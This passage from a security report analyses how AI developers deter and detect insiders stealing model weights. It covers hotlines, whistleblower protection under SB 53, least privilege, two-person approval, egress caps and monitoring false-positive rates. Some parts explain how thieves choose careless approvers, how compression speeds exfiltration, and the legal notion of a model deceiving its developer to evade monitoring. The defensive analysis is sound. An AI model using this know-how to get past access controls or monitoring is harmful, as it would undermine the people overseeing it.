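An engineer with a foreign buyer is much harder to deter. If the buyer offered $4 million, the developer in the first example would have to convince the engineer that it catches at least half of all thieves. If the buyer also threatened the engineer's family, even certain detection might not be enough to deter him.

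## Do hotlines and colleagues' reports catch insiders?

Colleagues' reports catch some insiders, mostly when the theft leaves visible signs. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases in the fraud examiners' survey. But US defence research has found that staff rarely report colleagues over security concerns, and that supervisors and officials often fail to pass on or act on what they know. There is little evidence that a hotline would catch an engineer who copies a file his job already allows him to open.

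### From suspicion to action

A report has to get through several steps before it stops a thief. Someone must notice an odd act, judge it serious and trust a channel enough to use it. Whoever receives the report must then assess it and act. The chance that all of this happens is

chance of stopping a theft = noticed × judged serious × reported × acted on in time

where each term is the share of cases that get through that step after getting through the ones before it.

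As an invented example, suppose colleagues notice 40% of thefts, judge half of those serious, and report half of the serious ones. If the company acts in time on half of the reports, reports stop 5% of thefts. If a better hotline raised the share of serious cases reported from 50% to 80%, reports would stop 8%. But if colleagues noticed only 4% of thefts, reports could stop at most 4%, even if every later step worked perfectly.

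Researchers disagree about how much to expect from colleagues' reports. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* blames most failures to stop insiders on human behaviour, such as delays in reporting coworkers, rather than on weak technology. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, call the evidence that such reporting is used or useful "slim". Both could be right, since late reports may be common in known cases even if nobody has shown that a reporting programme makes people report sooner.

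### Why colleagues stay silent

US government staff with security clearances are supposed to report colleagues whose behaviour may threaten security, but few do. Wood and Marshall-Mies studied this problem for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003). They interviewed 45 managers at 20 federal agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and staff. More than half of the agencies had a hotline, but staff rarely, if ever, used it for security concerns. No agency kept data on how well its reporting channels worked, so the managers could give only their impressions.

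Wood and Marshall-Mies also reviewed earlier studies of case files. In 864 cases in which someone lost a clearance, supervisors supplied 13% of the relevant information about military personnel and 4–5% of that about civilians and contractors. Coworkers supplied about 1% at most. In a sample of 4,721 routine reviews of people with clearances, coworkers told investigators something relevant in 1–3% of the reviews that included them, compared with 16–29% for ex-spouses. Wood and Marshall-Mies think coworkers probably know more than they tell. But most people under review have little to hide, and an ex-spouse may know about debts or drinking that a colleague never sees, so we can't tell from these figures how often coworkers withheld something and how often they had nothing to report.

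A 1992 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board is better evidence of witnesses staying silent, because it asked people who had seen wrongdoing what they did about it. Of 13,432 federal employees, 491 had seen at least one of four kinds of misconduct in the previous year.

| What employees saw | Number who saw it | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an official position for personal benefit | 281 | 35% |
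| Theft of government property | 140 | 37% |
| Theft of government funds | 47 | 53% |
| Bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |

Wood and Marshall-Mies suggest that people are more likely to report offences that seem more serious, although the figure for bribery is based on only 23 people. Someone who sees a colleague copy a file may consider it less serious than any of these offences, because nothing is missing afterwards.

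Employees who kept quiet said they thought nothing would be done, feared reprisals or didn't know what to report. Their fear of reprisals was reasonable, since about two-fifths of those who reported any kind of fraud, waste or abuse said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. Davison (2024) similarly summarises Holden and colleagues as finding that employees want to report, "but not at their own expense". Legal protection may encourage more of them to report. The share of federal employees who reported what they saw rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992, three years after a new law protected whistleblowers. Some agencies also began encouraging staff to raise problems in that period, so the law may not explain the whole rise.

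People's statements that they would report a coworker are a poor guide to whether they will. In a public opinion survey, four-fifths of respondents said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, although half of those would first ask the coworker to stop. But when MITRE staged recruitment approaches to employees, most didn't report them, even though the approaches came from strangers to whom they owed no loyalty.

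The federal employees in the focus groups said they would report a real threat but were reluctant to report colleagues' personal problems. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said. Two scholars reviewed the wider research for PERSEREC. Robert Giacalone thought clearer rules and training would raise reporting slightly, while Theodore Sarbin thought the taboo against informing on colleagues was too deep for a written policy to overcome. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of acts that plainly endanger security and a promise to keep the names of people who report them confidential. PERSEREC has since produced such a list, according to *Personnel Security*, a page from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

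Two spy cases suggest that a list could help. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a Navy spy, saw him copy a sensitive communications line without authorisation and knew that he took classified papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and nobody reported him before his arrest. Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, requested so many top-secret documents that he became a burden on the clerk who logged them. His supervisor thought he was a bad employee but didn't suspect a security problem until a coworker reported seeing him carry a package of top-secret material to a car.

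Whitworth's colleagues saw enough to report him but misjudged what they saw. A rule against taking classified papers home for any reason would have left them less to judge. An AI developer could have a similar rule against lending someone a building pass, as prosecutors say Linwei Ding did.

### Warnings that went no further

Jack Teixeira's colleagues also noticed warning signs, but his unit didn't act on them properly. Teixeira, a member of an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, shared top-secret documents on Discord, an online chat service. Police arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* describes a separate investigation by the Air Force Inspector General into whether his unit and others had followed the rules.

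According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the investigation found that people in the unit knew about Teixeira's "intelligence-seeking activities" and failed to take proper action. It found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing documents. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports that several officials intentionally failed to take required action. The penalties included removal from command.

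A hotline might have achieved little if its reports had gone back to the same officials. Supervisors can also have a reason to keep a problem quiet. Security managers in one study that Wood and Marshall-Mies reviewed said people worried about damaging the employee's career and making the unit's leaders look bad. A developer could reduce this risk by sending every report to someone outside the suspect's team as well as to the suspect's manager.

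Reports can also get lost between offices. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) compared records of serious events, such as arrests and positive drug tests, with the Defense Department's database of security incidents. Between 65% and 99% of the events had no matching report, depending on the type of event and how close in time the two records had to be to count as a match. For positive drug tests, the figure was 91–98%.

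The military already had the drug test results on file, so silence among colleagues can't explain why reports of them are missing. The matching may have missed some reports filed under another category or a later date, but that is unlikely to account for gaps this large. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommend adding such records to the security database automatically. A company could do the same with events that need no judgement, such as a lost laptop, and leave staff to report what computers can't record.

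### What a busy hotline may mean

A company that receives many reports may have more misconduct than others, or its staff may be more willing to speak up. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data covered 2004 to 2017 and came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems (Welch, *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, published by NAVEX). The study counted a system as more actively used if, among other things, it received more reports and the reports contained more information.

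Companies whose internal reporting systems were used more had fewer legal problems later. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes the researchers' estimate that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies vary) in use went with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. That is about one fewer pending lawsuit for every 26. The link was stronger over three years.

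Like recorded thefts, reports can be more numerous where there is less wrongdoing. Suppose one company has 40 incidents of misconduct a year and staff report 10% of them, while another has 20 and staff report half. The first company receives four reports and the second receives ten. The second company's managers also learn of half their problems, possibly in time to fix them. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, describe a high volume of reports as a sign that managers are trying to address such problems early.

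Some executives nevertheless told the researchers that their goal was to receive no reports at all. The researchers point out, in an article that NAVEX (2018) republished, that a company can easily achieve this by not telling its staff that the reporting system exists.

The link with lawsuits is only a correlation. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable, and good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Employees who trust their employer may be more willing to use its hotline and less inclined to sue, even if nobody acts on their reports. The study counted lawsuits in the following year, which makes it less likely that the lawsuits changed how much staff used the system but doesn't rule out these other explanations. Every company in the data had a reporting system, so the study can't show what happens when a company introduces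 one.

Lawsuits are also a poor measure of theft by staff, since many arise from harm a company does to others. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) has a similar limitation. It found that companies accused by whistleblowers reduced their misreporting and aggressive tax practices, compared with similar companies, for at least two years. This is evidence that whistleblowing can deter misconduct by companies, but it may have little bearing on theft by their employees.

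### What colleagues can notice about a copied file

People can often notice theft of money without checking logs. A supplier may question an invoice, a customer may complain about a missing payment, or a clerk may start to spend more than he earns. But an engineer who uses his normal permissions to copy a file looks the same to his colleagues as one who opens it for work, and he has no new money to spend if he hasn't sold it yet.

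Even visible wealth is an ambiguous sign. HSToday discusses an example from a US government security training centre, in which a coworker shows off an expensive new watch and becomes uncomfortable when asked how he could afford it. A colleague would need to know what the watch cost and that it wasn't a gift to draw the right conclusion. The sign would be weaker still at an AI developer, where many engineers could afford the watch honestly.

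People sometimes notice concerning behaviour before an insider is arrested. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) used public records to study 83 people convicted of offences related to removing US Defense Department material. Others had noticed such behaviour in 32 cases (39%). Nearly a quarter of the perpetrators had told someone other than an accomplice or the person they were working for.

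The 39% could be too low, because public records are often incomplete, or too high, because behaviour can seem more worrying after an arrest. The study also had no comparison group of honest employees, some of whom would surely have worried their colleagues too. Insiders most often carried material out of the building, usually in something like a bag or briefcase. A colleague might see that, as Pollard's did, but colleagues can't see a transfer of weights over a network.

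The perpetrators who talked may be easier to catch. They might have told a friend or former colleague who can't use the company's internal hotline, so a developer could also publish a reporting channel for outsiders. It should also take second-hand reports seriously. Welch writes that second-hand reports turned out to be more credible and valuable than people had thought, but he was writing about hotline reports in general, on the website of a company that sells hotlines.

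A competitor that used stolen weights only in private would not reveal the theft by launching a rival product, so a developer needs to give colleagues a chance to notice it earlier. Multi-party authorization can do this by requiring an engineer who wants to copy the weights to explain why to a colleague, who can refuse the request and also report an odd explanation.

### Whistleblowers and leak investigations

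AI developers also need staff to report dangers that the company creates, and efforts to catch leakers can discourage such reports. Suppose an engineer opens safety test results from another team, saves several of them and contacts someone outside the company. He may be stealing secrets, or he may be gathering evidence that a model is dangerous. A security team can't ignore such acts without missing thieves, but treating every one as a leak will frighten honest staff.

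California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the most capable AI models and is meant in part to protect staff who warn of serious risks. The state Senate Judiciary Committee argued in its analysis of an earlier version that experts who come forward need stronger protection because the models are complex and opaque and their development has little oversight.

California's SB 53 protects some employees more than others. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of its requirements, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around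 monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI finds the limits of "covered employee" unclear, so an engineer outside the safety team may not know whether he is protected until after he reports a risk.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the definition covers how a developer stores a model as well as how it uses one, so a covered employee who warned that badly guarded weights could help someone build such a weapon would have a good argument for protection.

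Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report these concerns anonymously, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. Under the requirements described in Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone accused in the report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers who rely on written notice must notify staff of their rights every year and have them acknowledge the notice.

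These duties address several of the reasons federal employees gave for keeping quiet. Monthly updates show that someone is dealing with the report, and anonymity reduces the fear of reprisal. Some developers had a written policy before the law required a channel, including OpenAI, which published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. Staff can learn from a policy where to go, but outsiders can't judge how well the channel works without knowing how many reports it receives and what the company does with them.

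Anonymity is hard to guarantee at a company that monitors its staff closely. If an engineer submits a report from a work laptop, the company's logs may show when he opened the form and which files he had just read. That risk is a good reason to have different people run the safety channel and leak investigations. The people who handle safety reports could answer to the board, and investigators would have no access to their records.

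Completely separating the safety team from investigators could help a thief, though. Each team might hold only part of the evidence, and the thief could claim that he had collected the files for a safety report. One solution is to let investigators who have evidence that files left the company ask the safety team only whether those files went into a report. The safety team would answer without revealing what the report said, but would pass on any report that accused a colleague of theft. The answer could still identify the person who made the report, so someone outside both teams should have to approve the question.

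Security staff also object that if employees could share secrets with anyone whenever they believed a model was dangerous, a leaker could use safety as an excuse, and the threat of punishment would deter fewer people. A training method published in good faith is as useful to a rival as a stolen one, and the developer can't make it secret again.

This objection is much weaker against SB 53, because the law protects reports to a short list of recipients. The text published by FindLaw lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or competitors. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, or that the developer has broken the law. Employees can usually explain a danger without handing over weights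 or source code, and an official who needs to see them could inspect them on the company's premises.

A foreign state could still steal secrets from a government office, just as it could from a developer. But staff who have no safe way to raise a concern may go to a journalist, and the developer then can't control who learns the secret. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, which fits this argument, but nobody has tested whether a trusted channel also reduces leaks.

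## How much do access controls limit what one person can take?

Access controls can stop most employees from copying a full set of model weights, and can slow down the few who still can. They do much less to protect a short document or a method that an engineer remembers. Four controls matter most for weights: giving fewer people access, letting people use a model without being able to copy it, requiring a second person's approval, and capping how much data can leave the network. The reasoning behind these controls is strong, but there are almost no field trials, so developers have to rely on expert judgement to decide how strict to be.

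### Fewer people with access, and for less time

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes how a company can apply least privilege. The company first sorts its data by how much harm misuse could do. In the chapter's example, anyone at the company can read public data, only groups with a business purpose can read sensitive data, and nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data. Model weights would belong in the highly sensitive class.

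The company then narrows what each permission allows. Barrett and colleagues prefer small tools that do one job to an administrator's login, which allows almost anything. In their example, a program delivers a new settings file to web servers. If the program logs in with broad powers, anyone who hijacks it can shut the servers down or read any data the program can reach. If it can only deliver a settings file, a hijacker can do little except deliver a bad one. Small tools also produce more useful logs, because they record what an engineer did, such as delivering a particular file, rather than just that she logged in as an administrator.

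Access can also expire. An engineer might have it only while on call, or only after requesting it. The company can also require each grant of access to have a reason that software can check. For example, a firm can let a support worker open a customer's record only while that customer has an open case. An AI developer could similarly require an engineer to cite an approved experiment before using the weights.

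RAND suggests limits on how many people should have each kind of access to the weights at its third security level, which should stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights under a cap on output, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. None would have permanent access.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each person with access has a chance *q* of stealing the weights in a year, and *n* people have access, then

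chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose that *q*, the chance that any one person with access steals the weights, is one in a thousand (an invented figure). The chance of a theft is then 63% if 1,000 people can copy the weights, 5% if 50 can, and 2% if 20 can. The real benefit of cutting access may be smaller, because the formula assumes that the people who keep their access are as honest as those who lose it, and that nobody targets them. A foreign intelligence service that learns who the 20 people are can concentrate on recruiting one of them.

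Expiry dates on access help most against someone who steals on impulse or hijacks a colleague's account, because on most days the account can't reach the weights. A patient thief can wait until his work gives him a good reason to request access. Least privilege also would not have stopped most of the thieves in the Carnegie Mellon sample, because their jobs gave them access to what they took.

### Using a model without copying it

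Engineers who need a model for their work rarely need a copy of its weights. RAND describes three ways to let them use the weights while making the weights hard to copy.

One way to limit access is to keep the weights on a server and let staff reach them only through programs that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, a program accepts text and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, researchers send in data and training signals and receive the results of the calculation. The security team has to check these programs thoroughly, because someone could copy all the weights by repeatedly running even a program that returned only one per request.

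For research that needs more freedom, RAND's second option lets researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights, but strictly limits the server's output. RAND suggests an overall ceiling of 1% of the size of the weights per year. A server that released 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, would release about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

Limits on individuals can still add up to a large total. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model, but all 50 accounts together could release 600 gigabytes, or 60% of the model, in a year. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but one attacker might hijack many accounts, so the developer needs a cap on the total as well as on each person.

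The third option is a room with computers that aren't connected to any outside network. Researchers can do whatever they want with the weights there, but they can't bring in phones or storage devices. People can't carry much data out in their heads or on paper, so the room protects weights but not insights. RAND notes that such rooms are expensive and hard to provide for many people.

These interfaces can also help approvers review requests more carefully. If direct-access requests fall from 1,000 a week to 50 because most work goes through a checked program, approvers have far more time for each one.

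### A second person's approval

Multi-party authorisation covers the tasks that still need the weights themselves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs access to the weights identifies herself with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person has to authorise the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. When a developer copies a full set of weights, for example to set up a new data centre, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each case and fix the number of copies in advance.

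Under this rule, a thief has to recruit a colleague or invent a request that looks legitimate. Either way, he leaves a record with two names on it, if the company stores its records where he can't alter them. According to Barrett and colleagues, the rule also catches honest mistakes, which gives engineers a reason to accept it even if they trust their colleagues.

The protection that two-person approval gives depends on what the second person approves. Companies often use it for broad permissions, such as membership of a group that can reach many systems. The approver then knows who wants access but not what they will do with it. Barrett and colleagues recommend approving specific actions where possible. A request to copy particular weights to a particular data centre is much easier to judge than a request to join the infrastructure group.

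Approvers also need to be able to refuse. An engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from her manager, or from someone standing over her desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals. An audit may come too late if the request was for a copy of the weights, so it would be safer to let approvers refer such requests before anyone acts on them.

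Another weakness is that if everyone uses the same kind of computer, an attacker who can break into the requester's workstation can probably break into the approver's too and approve his own request. Barrett and colleagues describe an extra step in which the requester confirms a risky action on a separately secured phone. This protects against hijacked computers but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm his own request. Requiring a second person's approval as well protects against both.

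Emergencies can require access that the normal rules would refuse, so Google has a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system. Barrett and colleagues call it "breakglass" and recommend restricting it to a small team and closely monitoring every use. Teams at Google typically review their own emergency access, because a colleague is well placed to notice when someone keeps opening things they don't need. But if staff use breakglass every day, individual uses no longer stand out, and the reviews can become a formality.

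### Careless approvers and chosen partners

Suppose that a thief acting alone asks for access he shouldn't have. Let *c* be the chance that the approver colludes with him, and *r* the chance that an honest approver signs without checking. If an honest approver who does check always refuses, then

chance that the request passes = c + (1 − c) × r

With invented values of 0.1% for *c* and 30% for *r*, this comes to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3, or about 30%. The next table shows the result when one of the two values changes.

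| Situation | c | r | Requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 30% | 30.1% |
| Nobody ever colludes | 0% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Collusion is ten times as common | 1% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Half as many approvers sign without checking | 0.1% | 15% | 15.1% |
| Almost all approvers check | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |

Careless approval matters far more than collusion here. Ruling out collusion would stop about one extra request in 1,400, while halving the share of careless approvals would stop about one in seven. A company that focuses on vetting approvers for loyalty but lets them approve 40 requests in a morning probably has the wrong priorities.

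However, *c* depends on the thief, because thieves choose their partners. About half of the frauds in the fraud examiners' survey involved two or more people, which would be very unlikely if accomplices were assigned at random. Suppose 100 colleagues could approve the request and each has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. If the thief can find that person and send him the request, *c* is 10% rather than 0.1%, and about 37% of requests pass.

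The thief can choose a careless approver just as easily, and at less risk, because he doesn't have to reveal his plan to anyone. An engineer soon learns which colleagues rarely read what they sign. If one of them approves 90% of requests unread, a thief who picks that colleague has about a 90% chance of approval, however careful everyone else is.

Letting software pick the approver at random would remove both choices, but it could pick someone who doesn't understand the work. Barrett and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in choosing who should review logs. A teammate knows what an action does and may recognise a harmful one even when it is well disguised, but is also more likely to be a friend of the person being reviewed. A developer could draw the approver at random from people who know the work but belong to another team.

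A second approver adds less protection when she trusts the first one's signature, as she may. Two approvers who decided independently would cut a thief's chance of getting a request approved from 30% to 9%, but if the second signs 80% of the requests that the first has approved, the chance falls only to 24%. Hiding the first decision until both have answered would keep it from influencing the second.

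The formula also assumes that a careful approver can recognise a theft. If the thief has a real project that requires the weights, his reason will be true, and checking it won't expose him. *r* should therefore include honest approvers whom he deceives. For a trusted engineer with a plausible task, *r* could be much higher than 30%.

A developer can measure part of this without waiting for a theft by submitting 100 test requests with invalid reasons, such as an experiment that ended last month, and counting how many are approved. If 30 were approved, the true rate would probably be between about 21% and 40%. That is precise enough to show whether approvers usually check the reasons, and the developer could repeat the test after changing the procedure. The test would not measure *c*, since an honest colleague who submits a test request doesn't invite anyone to collude.

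### Caps on outgoing data

An egress limit caps the total data that can leave the servers. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argues that because model weights are so large, such a cap might stop even an attacker who fully controls the servers from stealing them.

To cap outgoing traffic, a developer places the weights on a network with as few exits as possible and measures the traffic through each. A device at each exit blocks or slows anything above the cap. This device has to be separate from the servers, or someone who controls the servers could change the cap too. RAND's fourth security level calls for hardware to enforce the cap. The cap can allow short bursts of traffic as long as the day's total stays within the limit.

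The time needed to copy a file is

time = size of file ÷ rate at which data can leave

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The table compares it with a five-megabyte document.

| Rate at which data can leave | Weights (1 terabyte) | Document (5 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5 seconds |
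| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 50 seconds |

At the slowest rate, a thief would need almost four months to copy the weights but less than a minute to copy the document. The limit therefore protects the weights, but it wouldn't stop a thief from taking the document, which might contain the method that produced the model.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression cuts the time needed for theft from months to days. RAND advises developers to leave a wide margin when they set a transfer limit, by assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the stored file. Under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, the weights would then take about 12 days to copy out, rather than 116.

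The delay is useful only if someone notices the transfer before it ends. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of noticing it on any given day (an invented figure). Over 116 days, the chance of noticing it in time is 1 − 0.98^116, or about 90%. Over 11.6 days it is 21%, and over 2.2 hours about 0.2%. A slow transfer may look more like normal traffic, which would lower the daily chance and reduce the benefit of the delay.

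A cap on outbound data must be high enough to let customers' text through. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day, and assumes a frontier model's weights are roughly the same size. A cap just high enough for that text would, in principle, let someone take the weights in a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would be noticed because every customer would be cut off. If he could use 1% of it unnoticed, he would need 100 days. The paper proposes compressing the text sent to customers so that the developer can lower the cap.

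These sizes are uncertain. In a comment on Rinberg and colleagues' post, a reader estimates that each data centre sends out one to ten terabytes of text a day and that a model's weights take up the same range. If a data centre sends ten terabytes a day and the model takes up one, a thief could copy the model in a day using a tenth of the traffic. A developer can set a much lower cap on outgoing data from researchers' servers, which don't serve customers and mostly need to return test results and charts.

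A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying a storage device out of the data centre. RAND's third level therefore includes regular searches for unauthorised devices and at least two locked entrances or guarded checkpoints between any public space and the machines.

### Strong reasoning and few trials

The four controls are supported by different kinds of evidence. An egress limit has the firmest support because its main effect follows from arithmetic, as data can't leave through a connection faster than the connection allows. The limit can still fail if the developer overlooks another connection or sets the cap too high. The developer can test for both problems by having staff try to get a large dummy file out, and RAND's fourth level includes regular attempts of this kind. Such tests show whether the limit holds, but not how many thieves it would stop or how many would steal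 something smaller instead.

Interfaces that prevent copying can be tested in a similar way. The test requests described earlier would show how often approvers in multi-party authorization are careless, but Barrett and colleagues publish no such figures for Google. They write that least privilege "will definitely improve your organization's security posture", which is probably right, but they don't say how many thefts it has prevented or how many requests approvers have refused. Google has run these systems on a very large scale, so its engineers' account is good evidence that the controls are workable. Linwei Ding's theft from Google is only weak evidence against their account, because his job already gave him access to confidential information.

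Research on outcomes adds little, since Woods and Seymour's review gives no separate result for theft by staff. To measure the effect, a study would have to compare thefts before and after a company narrowed access, and detect thefts equally well in both periods. That is difficult because narrower access usually comes with better logs, which reveal more thefts. Such a study would be most practical for common misuse that software already counts, such as improper access to hospital patient records.

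The remaining evidence is expert judgement, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about two of these controls. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Some called limits on output incredibly useful and saw little harm to legitimate work, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive. RAND does not report how many experts took each side. The experts disagreed partly about how much the controls would disrupt work, which a developer could find out for itself.

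### The cost to research speed

Stricter access controls slow research, most obviously because researchers have to wait for approval. RAND also proposes that security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, and accepts that this may cause a significant delay. Some work may have to stop or change completely. According to RAND, much of the popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) needs full access to the weights, so it fits none of RAND's three options.

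Access limits also keep some useful work from being started, a loss that is harder to see. Barrett and colleagues favour giving software engineers broad access to source code, because they learn from it and fix problems outside their own jobs. They add that openness makes it harder for an engineer to write inappropriate code unnoticed. But an AI company's source code contains many of its algorithmic insights, so it has more to lose from this openness than many other firms.

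Controls that are too awkward can also fail, because people find ways around them. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers without an adequate place to test their software will test it on the live system. Similarly, researchers who wait two days for each approval may ask for broader permissions than they need, or keep old permissions in case they need them again.

Anthropic reports that stricter review of code changes didn't significantly slow its engineers, partly because it uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes. It gives no figures and doesn't report how its egress limits or two-party control affect research. Anthropic described its egress limits in 2025 as preliminary, so any disruption they caused then could increase as it tightens them. It also found that setting the limits had an unexpected benefit, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

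A developer could begin by adding up the time lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 researchers each make two requests a week, wait 30 minutes for each, and can't do anything else useful in the meantime. Each request also takes an approver five minutes. The weekly cost is

100 × 30 minutes + 100 × 5 minutes ≈ 58 hours

This is about 3% of the researchers' working time. At $300 an hour over 50 weeks, it costs $875,000 a year. That is nearly twice the $450,000 that the developer in the earlier example could justify spending on a control to protect its own profits, but less than 1% of what the harm to third parties would justify. An average may not show the worst delays, so the developer should also record the longest waits and what work they delayed.

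Time lost is only a proxy for slower research. A better test would introduce the control to teams in random order and compare teams that have it with those still waiting. The developer could measure how long teams take from idea to finished experiment, how many experiments they abandon and how often they use emergency access. It should choose these measures in advance and include some judgement of quality, since a team can run more experiments by choosing easier ones.

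A trial of how much access controls slow research is far more feasible than a trial of how much they reduce theft, because researchers run experiments every week and theft is very rare. A few dozen teams might be enough to detect a large slowdown within months, but not one of 1% or 2%. Teams would also need time to get used to the new system, so results from the first weeks could overstate the lasting slowdown.

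## Can monitoring pick out a thief among honest staff?

Monitoring can pick out some thieves, but thieves are so rare that most of the people it flags will be honest. In tests on real company networks, detectors ranked the users behind many staged thefts near the top of a list of suspects, usually among many innocent users. None of those tests involved model weights. The detectors mainly looked for unusual behaviour, so they might miss a theft by an engineer who handles a model's weights every day to train it.

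Caputo, Maloof and Stephens point out in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* that access controls can't stop a rogue employee who needs the files for his work. Companies therefore also monitor what staff do with their access.

### From records to alarms

A company can record who opened, copied or deleted a file, what people uploaded, emailed, printed or searched for, and when they came through a door. *Detecting Malicious Insiders in Military Networks* recommends combining sources such as printer logs, logins, card readers and telephone records, because together they give earlier and more accurate warnings. For example, when an intern used Linwei Ding's badge at Google, the door records alone would have looked normal, but a login from China on the same day would have contradicted them.

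Turning raw records into evidence about a person takes work. Programs save files and install updates by themselves, and these actions can look like the user's own. Many records also don't name anyone. In one set of network data, 83% of events had no user attached at first, and researchers had to infer the user from the same computer's activity just before and after.

The company then needs a way to decide which events to investigate. A rule raises an alarm when someone does a specific thing, such as copying more than a set amount to a removable drive. An anomaly detector estimates what is normal for an engineer, based on her own past behavior or that of colleagues in the same job, and raises an alarm when she departs from it. Rules catch only what the people who wrote them foresaw. Anomaly detectors can catch new methods, but they also flag people who have just changed projects or are working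 late to meet a deadline.

Many systems combine the alarms into a score for each person, so an analyst can start with the highest scores. The analyst checks whether the person's job, projects or past activity explain the behaviour, and may ask a manager. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the next steps are to preserve the records, cut off access and begin a formal investigation. Discretion matters throughout, because the person is probably innocent.

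### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 2,000 staff and two of them steal each year. The base rate, meaning the share of staff who steal, is one in a thousand. Over the year, the company's monitoring flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. That 1% is the false-positive rate. The company can expect

true alarms: 2 × 90% = 1.8

false alarms: 1,998 × 1% ≈ 20

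Its precision, the share of alarms that point to a real thief, is 1.8 / 21.8, or about 8%. Eleven out of every twelve people it flags have done nothing wrong. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of thieves flagged and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
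|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Monitoring flags every thief | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Monitoring flags only 0.1% of honest staff | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| Thieves are ten times as common | 18 | 20 | 48% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% of thieves barely changes the precision, which is the share of flagged staff who are thieves, while cutting the false-positive rate raises it a great deal. A vendor that advertises only its product's detection rate therefore leaves out the false-positive rate, which is more important.

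The false-positive rate also means little without a stated time period. If the monitoring flagged 1% of honest staff every day instead of every year, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms over 250 working days, while the number of thieves would still be two.

A system with 8% precision can still be useful. Someone it flags is about 80 times as likely to be a thief as the average employee, which is a good reason to spend an hour looking at the records but far from enough to justify dismissing anyone.

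### What raises precision

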